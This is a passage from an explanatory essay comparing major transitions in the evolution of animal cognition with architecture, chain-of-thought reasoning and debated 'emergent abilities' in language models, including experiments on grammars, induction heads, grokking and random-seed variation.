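The simplest type of nervous system is decentralised. The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a net of neurons throughout its body and no brain. Neurons carry signals faster and more precisely than drifting chemicals do, so a larger body can coordinate its movements. The hydra's neurons form three separate networks: one narrows the body, one pulls it into a ball and one stretches it out in response to light. Animals with nerve nets can learn to ignore a harmless touch, and sea anemones seem to learn simple associations.

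Flatworms have a centralised nervous system, with a brain in the head, near the sense organs, and nerve cords running down the body. Control is mostly feed-forward, with signals travelling one way from the senses through the brain to the muscles. Because information from different senses meets in one place, flatworms can learn about combinations of stimuli and the context in which something happens. Central control also made complex bodies with limbs possible.

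Insect brains have a recurrent architecture. In a fruit fly's brain, loops connect the sensory regions with those that prepare movements, so the output of one step can feed back into earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. The brain can also send itself a copy of a movement command and use it to cancel the shift in view that the movement causes.

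Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated architecture, in which several recurrent systems run in parallel and interact. Despite the name, the parts needn't form layers. A bird's pallium, whose cells form clusters, also counts as laminated. In mammals, loops through one set of deep structures select goals, while loops through the cerebellum refine the movements that achieve them. With practice, control of a movement partly shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Having parallel pathways also means that one can take on a new function while the others continue with the old one.

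The fifth type, reflective, has only one example, the human brain. Programmers use "reflection" for a program's ability to read and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit the task. For example, someone who follows spoken instructions for long division performs a new sequence of operations without growing a new circuit. Barron and colleagues leave open whether language made reflection possible or reflection made language possible.

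An anatomist could see the differences between the first four types, at least roughly, though the boundaries are matters of degree. For example, the nematode worm has some recurrent connections, but Barron and colleagues class it as centralised because its overall flow of information runs forward. They link the fifth type, reflection, to the frontal lobes but define it by what it does, so it is the weakest example of changed wiring.

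### What makes a change a transition

Earlier writers had proposed many turning points in cognitive evolution, including imagination, language and the ability to share goals. Barron and colleagues see a dilemma in such proposals. If the new ability was useful at once, ordinary natural selection explains it, and the idea of a transition is unnecessary. If it mainly benefited distant descendants, those benefits can't explain why it evolved, because natural selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits.

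Proponents of this view separate the cause of a transition from its consequences. A new architecture spreads because it does the old job with fewer resources. Efficiency matters a great deal, since the human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses 20 percent of its energy. For example, connecting ten organs directly to one another takes 45 links, while connecting each of them to a central brain takes ten. Recurrence also saves neurons, because a network that sends a signal round the same loop five times can do the work of five feed-forward layers with the neurons of one.

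The lineage may gain no new ability when this happens. By their criterion, the change counts as a transition because it alters what can evolve afterwards. An animal with the change and one without it might behave identically, but only the first animal's descendants could easily evolve, say, a memory for sequences. Once those descendants depend on the new functions, the change is unlikely to be reversed.

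The theory is hard to test because brains don't fossilise, and Barron and colleagues describe their explanations as accounts of how the transitions could possibly have happened. They also deny that the sequence is a ranking. A nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and recurrent systems need more training before they are useful, so a short-lived animal may be better off without one.

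### Grammars as a measure of cognition

To test whether a layout matters, researchers need a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on the animal or machine doing the task. One candidate is the hierarchy of formal grammars, which ranks sets of strings by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages are near the bottom, followed by context-free languages, which need a stack, and then context-sensitive languages. Linguists have divided the regular languages into finer classes. In *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy* (2011), Rogers and Pullum applied these classes to studies of the sound patterns that humans and other animals can recognise. In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024), Klein and Barron proposed describing transitions by where a nervous system falls on the hierarchy.

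The hierarchy describes the pattern that a system responds to, and very different mechanisms can respond to the same pattern. This leads to some odd results when the hierarchy is used to measure cognition. A Venus flytrap has to count to two, because it closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* places this behaviour in the third of the finer classes, although the plant has no neurons. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* found that recurrent networks resembled human learners more than feed-forward networks did at every level tested, but cautioned that the hierarchy doesn't fully reflect how hard people find a grammar.

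### Training networks on seven kinds of grammar

All three authors of the 2023 theory took part in the most direct test of it. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, trained small artificial networks to tell correct strings from incorrect ones. For each grammar they generated 500 of each, all twelve letters long and drawn from an alphabet of six. The networks trained on 800 strings and then classified the other 200. (The methods section gives a 70/30 split instead.)

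The networks had between 32 and 512 neurons, in steps of 32, arranged in one to three layers. Feed-forward networks received the whole string at once. Recurrent networks read it through a window one to twelve letters wide, which moved one letter at a time, and they updated an internal state at each step. Some recurrent networks also had gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each step. Gates make training more stable. Voudouris and colleagues also built a laminated version of each type by splitting its inner layers into two separate channels that joined only at the end.

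They then used a statistical model to estimate how each type would score if the number of neurons, the number of layers and the other features were held constant. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Class of grammar | What makes a string correct | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | Contains only permitted groups of neighbouring letters | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
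| Locally testable | Must also contain certain groups | 91.2 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Threshold testable | Must contain certain groups exactly once | 92.5 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| Threshold testable with order | Must contain them once and in a set order | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Monadic second-order | Repeats a block a multiple of two (or three) times | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Context-free | Second half mirrors, repeats or matches the first | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
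| Context-sensitive | Three parts match letter by letter | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

Gated recurrent networks did best on every class of grammar. They beat feed-forward networks by 0.7 to 2 points on the four simplest classes and by 2.8 to 3.7 points on the three hardest. Voudouris and colleagues take this as evidence that recurrence matters more as problems get more complex. The pattern is less clear when the gains are measured as proportional reductions in errors. Gated recurrent networks made half as many errors as feed-forward networks on context-sensitive grammars, but they also made over a third fewer on the easiest class, about the same reduction as on context-free grammars.

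Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on five of the seven classes. (Voudouris and colleagues write that the recurrent networks also did worse on context-sensitive grammars, but the scores they report are higher.) This is probably because plain recurrent networks are unstable to train. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to the barrier in an evolutionary transition, where a new layout may be a handicap until something else makes it work. The comparison is reasonable and fits the theory's claim that such changes are rare.

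Lamination gave no overall advantage. It lowered the score by about half a point on context-sensitive grammars and by less on the other classes, except for one where the score rose slightly. This suggests that extra structure alone doesn't help. But Barron and colleagues define lamination as parallel systems that interact, and the channels in these networks didn't interact until the final layer, so the experiment barely tested their idea. Voudouris and colleagues suggest trying other tasks and other designs for laminated networks.

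Feed-forward networks scored at least 86.8 percent on every class, so the scores don't show that recurrent networks gained a new ability. The input format is better evidence that they did. A recurrent network reads a string piece by piece and can therefore take one of any length, while a feed-forward network built for twelve letters can't take a longer string.

The short strings also let networks avoid the memory demands that define the harder classes. In one of the context-free grammars, the first letter determines which letters may come seventh, the second determines the eighth, and so on. A seven-letter window covers both letters in each pair, so the network needn't remember the first half of the string. Recurrent networks did best on context-free grammars with this window size. On context-sensitive grammars, where matching letters are four places apart, they did best with a window of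 five. The incorrect strings in these grammars broke the rule at every pair, so checking one pair was enough to reject them. This may be why the networks found the top of the hierarchy easier than the middle.

A sliding window has another benefit that has little to do with feedback. The network applies the same connections at every position, so it learns the rule once, while a feed-forward network has to learn it separately for each pair of positions. A network with a sliding window and no recurrence might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

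The experiment also didn't hold every kind of size constant. With a single layer of 512 neurons, the feed-forward version has 72 inputs, and so about 37,000 connections into the layer. A plain recurrent layer that reads one letter at a time has only six inputs, plus another 262,000 connections from the layer back to itself, and a gated layer has about three times as many connections in total. Someone who favours the capacity view could credit these extra connections, but they can't be the whole explanation, because plain recurrent networks had them too and mostly did worse.

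### Objections to lists of transitions

Biologists have argued for decades about what belongs on a list of major transitions in evolution. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the original list in 1995, using two criteria. A change could qualify because smaller units joined into a new individual, as in the origin of multicellular bodies, or because it introduced a new way of passing on information, as human language did. Critics call the list a miscellany, and several want to keep only the first criterion, which would exclude all changes in brains.

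Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, largely accepts this criticism of the old list but defends the new one. He treats cognitive transitions as a separate category with its own criterion, and thinks Barron and colleagues apply their criterion consistently. He is more critical of their explanation, because whether a brain is efficient depends on how the animal lives, and they say little about that or about how brains develop. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka give learning a more active role. They argue that animals first adapt through flexible behaviour, and that selection for better learning then reshapes the nervous system. Saberi thinks the two explanations are compatible, since what an animal does helps determine which wiring saves energy.

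The later types also have less support from anatomy than the earlier ones. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) traces how cells formed tissues and organs that coordinate the body. Nerve nets and central brains match clear steps in this process. The paper also adds an earlier step, a "transition zero", in which cells coordinated without neurons, as in sponges. Recurrence, lamination and reflection, the types that matter most for advanced abilities, match the process only loosely.

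Wiring can also be a poor guide to computation. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor of an early home computer. They knew every connection among its roughly 3,500 transistors and could find transistors whose removal stopped one video game but not another, but they still could not identify the chip's main functional parts.

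In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place systems on a map with several dimensions rather than choosing between gradual change and separate kinds. The map has large gaps between clusters, which they attribute to accidents of evolution, physical limits and design constraints. On this view, a gap between two groups of animals does not prove that there is a threshold between them.

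Architecture and size are also hard to separate, because the later types generally have more neurons. There are exceptions. A hydra's diffuse nervous system can have several thousand neurons, while a nematode's centralised one has only 302, so centralisation didn't require a larger number. But the scheme puts goldfish, crocodiles, crows and chimpanzees in the same type, so any differences in ability among them need another explanation, and neuron count is an obvious candidate.

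### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions and then processes it independently of the other positions. Within a single pass, information never returns from a later layer to an earlier one, so the pass is feed-forward in Barron and colleagues' terms. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can each depend on the one before, however long the input is.

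Suppose a model reads a list of instructions for shuffling five cups and has to give their final order. There are 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 memory states can follow any number of shuffles, which makes the problem a regular language. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain why a transformer that answers immediately probably can't solve it for lists of every length in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Such a transformer can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can, and most computer scientists believe, without a proof, that these circuits can't follow the cups.

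Predictions based on the hierarchy of grammars would be misleading here. Strings such as AAABBB rank above the cup problem in the hierarchy, but a shallow circuit can easily check them by testing in parallel whether the first half is all As and the second half all Bs.

Whether a bigger model escapes this limit depends on how it grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need an impractically large increase in width (the amount of information each layer handles at each position). Slightly more depth probably does help, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A model could get that depth without adding parameters by running the same layers repeatedly, which is recurrence in the ordinary sense.

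Like the log log *n* theorem, these results concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can infer little from them about any particular model. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. With 96 layers, it might in principle handle any list that fits in its context window, though it may not learn this method in training. The limit is more serious for problems with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division each time.

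### Written reasoning as a form of recurrence

When a model writes, it adds each new token to its input and runs again. If it writes intermediate results before its answer, it can use them in later passes. In the cup problem, it can write down the current order after each shuffle, so it only has to work out one shuffle at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state".

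The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds no new class of problems. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a slightly modified transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of steps is proportional to the length itself. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* steps.

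These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained transformers on four tasks, including tracking rearrangements and repeated squaring. Without written steps, the models either needed many layers for the serial tasks or failed at them. With written steps, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. Written steps have also helped on ordinary problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on school mathematics in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 20.6 percent right when it wrote out its working and 5.2 percent when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

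The loop through the model's written tokens carries much less information than the loops in an insect's brain. A choice among 50,000 possible tokens carries about 16 bits. The model can also use its internal states from earlier tokens, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced, so the written token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom.

### Architecture, procedure or scale

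During 2025 and 2026, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding correct final answers. This is better described as a change of procedure than of architecture, because it added no new wiring. In 2020, GPT-3 already fed each token it generated back into its input. The later training changed what models generated and fed back.

Scale then determined how much the new procedure could achieve. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) treats the length of a model's output as a computational resource. A model that writes ten times as many tokens does roughly ten times as much arithmetic with the same parameters, and can carry out a much longer chain of dependent steps. Reasoning training also uses a lot of computing power. But using the extra computation for a wider single pass would not have added the same serial steps, so "more scale"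 does not fully describe the change.

Barron and colleagues might reasonably call the result a new computational architecture anyway, because it changes the memory and control flow available to the model. Among their types, it most closely matches reflection. A model that writes "check the smallest case first" and then does so has represented its next operation in language and followed it. *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, Science in Public's 2023 press release about their theory, said AI had a long way to go before it could join the list. That claim is harder to defend for models that write and revise their own plans, at least by the theory's definition of reflection. Counting these models as reflective would also break the theory's order, in which each type builds on the ones before, because they have no recurrence within a pass.

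Written reasoning arguably meets the criterion about later possibilities too. Once models could use their own working, developers could improve them by training on longer problems, without enlarging the network. The explanation has to differ from the one for animals, because natural selection favours a new layout only if it brings an immediate saving, while developers can adopt one because they expect it to help later. Developers can also abandon a layout or combine it with another design, so the barriers that make transitions rare in animals may be much lower in AI.

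## The view that sudden AI abilities are produced by the tests

The capacity view and the architecture view both try to explain why larger systems gain new abilities. Some researchers think the most famous AI cases need no such explanation, because the models improved steadily and only their test scores jumped. If these researchers are right, a model that fails a test completely may still be close to passing it.

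### The jumps reported in 2022

The dispute grew out of a survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gathered published results for several families of language models, each trained at a range of sizes, and looked for emergent abilities. In most of the tests, a model saw a few solved examples and then had to answer a new question. Scores typically stayed near the level of guessing while training compute grew many times over, then rose well above it. Here are some of their examples:

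| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
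| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |

These sizes differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so no single size separates capable models from incapable ones.

The test of word meanings shows the risk of blaming architecture too quickly. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, in which each word can draw only on the words before it, and suggested training a model of similar size that uses the words on both sides. PaLM, a much larger Google model, later beat chance without that change.

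Wei and colleagues also sorted the tests in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. They listed 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On many others, including one about tracking shuffled objects, no model did better than guessing. The sorting required judgement, so two of the researchers had to agree on each emergent case. They listed naming chemical elements as improving smoothly, but their critics later used the same task as an example of a published jump. No kind of task was especially likely to jump, and mathematics tasks jumped less often than most.

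The data had wide gaps. DeepMind's Gopher family had models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, but none in between. A steady improvement over a 40-fold range looks like a jump if researchers measure only the two ends. Size also didn't fully determine which models succeeded. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model did not, despite using less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the PaLM model had better training data and a better way of splitting numbers into digits.

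### How steady progress can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces the jumps. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right, so a long sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as gibberish. (Many animal tests are pass-or-fail too.)

Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*^20.

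| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of errors in 20 steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A model that goes from 50 to 80 percent on each step has improved a great deal, but its score only rises from near zero to 1 percent. Going from 80 to 99 percent then adds about 80 percentage points. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 1 percent will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time.

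The same formula connects test scores to scaling laws. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so the chance of getting *k* tokens right in a row is

*p*^*k* = e^(−*k* × loss)

As models grow, the loss on each token can fall smoothly while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

However, the formula also limits how much of a jump the scoring can explain. For a score to rise from 10 to 80 percent, *k* × loss has to fall from 2.3 to 0.22, so the loss on each token must fall about tenfold, however long the answer is. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by at least as much as this 10-to-80 percent increase between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold increase in size. If the loss on each digit had shrunk as slowly as the parameter term in the scaling law of Hoffmann's team (exponent 0.34), a tenfold fall would have taken a model nearly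 a thousand times larger. So GPT-3 was probably improving much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. All-or-nothing scoring hid the early part of this improvement but doesn't explain its speed.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model either has or hasn't learned the method for a sum, its errors will cluster, and its chance of a perfect answer will be closer to *p* than to *p*^20. A model that checks its own work can also correct a wrong step.

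### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and performance improved steadily instead. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. Longer answers lowered the exact score roughly as *p*^*k* predicts.

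This is good evidence that the smaller models had some arithmetic ability. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because there were only four models and none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Next, they looked at BIG-Bench. A real new ability should appear under any reasonable scoring method, but they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 methods. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92 percent of the jumps appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The latter gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two methods. If it uses them for most tasks, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause.

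They also took the tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Again the jumps disappeared. Some of the original jumps may have been flukes, since researchers had so many combinations of task, score and model family to choose from. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million, but the figures they give multiply to 88,000.)

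Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, a new ability seemed to appear. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily, but the improvement looked sudden when a network earned a point only for getting every character in a set right.

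The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors argue more cautiously that the published cases might be a mirage, and they state explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

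### Scores that improve without any learning

Other scientists replied that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, as Quanta Magazine reported. One reason is that smooth scores can mislead too. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Consider two models that know nothing about a set of four-option questions:

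- One puts all its probability on an option chosen at random. It scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.5.
- The other puts 25 percent on every option. It always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The second model has half the Brier score of the first but picks the right answer no more often. Language models seem to change in a similar way as they grow. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so their loss improved while their accuracy was still at chance. The probabilities for right and wrong answers moved apart only at a certain scale, and test scores rose at that same scale. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores are therefore weak evidence that it was learning the answers gradually.

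Partial credit hasn't settled the question either. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with methods that reward partly correct text, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that even with one of these methods, ROUGE-L-Sum, a small rise in errors lowers the score sharply.

This part of the dispute is only about score jumps. A steady rise in the number of correct digits doesn't show whether small and large models add in the same way, so it can't rule out a change of mechanism. It also can't rule out a change of reach on some other task.

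### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Some improvements remain sudden even with better scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested copies saved throughout training on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems in the two languages, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

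For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. This measure isn't all-or-nothing, and a model can't improve it just by becoming less confident in random guesses. The threshold still appeared. They used this measure only on the exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat part of the curve for the mathematics problems, which take several correct steps.

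The finding supports a score jump in a loose sense. Once the loss falls below the threshold, scores start to climb, but they do so gradually. Neither model size nor training time sets the threshold by itself. At the same loss, models of different sizes had about the same score, so a small model could match a larger one by training on more text. This counts against a change of reach, at least between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. When the amount of text is fixed, though, larger models reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size.

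The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du's models, because loss depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens. It also doesn't help predict where the next threshold might be, because a score that stays at the level of guessing looks the same just before a threshold as it does far from one.

### Circuits that form suddenly during training

Researchers can also look inside a model for sudden changes. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which control how much information each position takes from each earlier position. Some of them become induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. For example, if "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage and the latest word is "Harry", an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". This takes heads in two different layers:

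1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each word a record of the word before it. The position of "Potter" now carries a record of "Harry".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position whose record matches the latest word. It finds "Potter" and copies it into the prediction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that these heads form in a short window of training. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training procedure, and some small models went through it in the same way on different training data. The researchers compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Afterwards the model was worse at predicting a word when the previous word had appeared earlier followed by a different word, which is the mistake a model would make if it had started to copy earlier patterns.

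*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the role of these heads by cutting connections in a small two-layer network. The network's loss fell suddenly, almost to zero, as induction heads formed in its second layer. After that, cutting the direct link from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. Earlier in training, those heads had helped make the predictions, perhaps by a simpler method. The network had therefore changed its mechanism, and cutting connections shows this more directly than behaviour alone can. However, the evidence concerns training time, because the network stayed the same size throughout.

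Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connected such changes to model size. They used the openly available Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in ten versions that differed only in random seed, which sets a model's random starting values. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated string. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right next token, so no pass mark could have created a jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Most copies were saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

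They then took attention patterns from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. With the patterns of 16 heads in place, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could, so it had lacked little else that the task required. Larger models developed the right patterns earlier on average, and more reliably. All ten versions at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to continue the repeated string, while some of the smaller ones never did. Training therefore produced the change of mechanism, and model size affected when it happened and how likely it was.

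In a simpler experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sharp steps as the network learned one output bit after another. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the relevant inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The steps had been sharp because the right three inputs for each output were hard to find.

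A smooth scaling law is compatible with either gradual or sudden learning of any one skill, which weakens an important argument for gradual progress. The loss in a scaling law is an average over a vast number of tokens. If a model learns thousands of small skills suddenly, but at different times, the average will still fall smoothly.

Sudden changes aren't necessarily unpredictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as much training. The study used a minimal task and a simplified transformer, and the random variation in Pythia suggests that full models will be less regular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the search for internal signs that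 come before such changes.

Grokking is a more striking case of delayed learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of problems such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks got every training problem right early on but did no better than chance on problems they hadn't seen. After much more training, they got all of the new problems right too. The natural interpretation is that they first memorised the answers and later learned the rule, which would be a change of mechanism. Once again, the improvement depended on training time and not on size.

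Grokking also depended on how the researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic problems where Power's team had found it. They trace the delay to a mismatch between the parameter values that fit the training data and those that work on new problems. A long delay before a sudden improvement is therefore partly a product of the training method, and developers may be able to shorten it.

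### The same model with different luck

Developers normally train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell a lucky run from a typical one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of model 200 times with different random seeds.

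At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. So the difference between success and failure was real, but the size at which a single series of models seemed to jump depended partly on chance.

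For example, suppose the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size will see only whether each model succeeds or fails, which doesn't show that the underlying chance rose steadily. About 39 percent of the time, some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

Full training runs of large language models are too expensive to repeat many times, so Zhao and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times. The training data was 90 percent news and 10 percent questions from the MMLU exams. One group of runs scored near zero because the models couldn't give answers in multiple-choice form. The other group scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. All 80 runs of a model three times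 larger scored around or above that level.

A jump on an exam may therefore come more from learning the format than from learning the subject. But this can't fully explain the threshold Du and colleagues found on their exams, because their models improved steadily on a reading test with much the same format.

The addition experiment also gives some support to a change of reach. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, although they did perfectly on sums of familiar lengths. With eight attention heads in each layer, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. The researchers tried so many seeds that bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the failures, whereas chance is much harder to rule out in most animal experiments. The result still doesn't prove that one layer could never be enough. An extra layer adds a step to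 the computation as well as more parameters, so the result fits both the architecture view and the capacity view.

Most models that learned the task were well above this minimum size. When a developer's largest model is the first to succeed, some smaller ones might also have succeeded with a different random seed.

A separate grammar experiment showed a change of mechanism with model size. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure, as in English, and the other only on word order. The test used sentences for which the rules gave different answers, so a model that followed the English rule would score 100 percent and one that followed word order would score zero. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent, so they followed neither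 rule consistently. The six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100 percent, but a few scored zero.

All these experiments used models far smaller than today's. A very large model will probably learn to continue a repeated string whatever its seed. But some harder skills may always be only just within its range, and luck could still matter for those.

### When a jump in the score is a jump in the harm

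Defenders of emergence can grant that exact-match scoring creates some of the jumps and still think the jumps matter, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a network that needs 20 steps fails if any of them fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, it will complete such an attack about three times as often. Token edit distance would show a modest improvement, but the harm to victims depends on how many attacks are completed. Wei and colleagues similarly thought exact match was the only sensible score for unscrambling words, because a partly unscrambled word is still wrong.

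For tasks like these, the critique implies that developers should measure progress on individual steps, which may give some warning of a jump in completed tasks, though the consequences will still change suddenly.

The harm could even come before the score jumps. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the 20-step attack on about 1 percent of attempts, so a short test would probably show a score at or near zero. But an attacker who can try 100 times has a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the single-attempt score is a better guide to the risk.

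Jumps can also come from changes in how people use or train a model, even when the model is no larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea of emergent abilities to reasoning models. Scoring can exaggerate these gains too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

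## The view that brains and AI models are too different to compare

The capacity view and the architecture view both use animals and AI models as evidence about the same question. That only works if adding neurons to a brain is something like adding parameters to a model. There are several largely independent reasons to doubt this, so answering one does not answer the others.

### Matching parameters to neurons or synapses

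People often switch units when comparing brains with AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* moves from animals with more neurons to "AIs with more neurons", and mentions parameters as a related quantity. Whether we count neurons or parameters greatly changes the result of the comparison.

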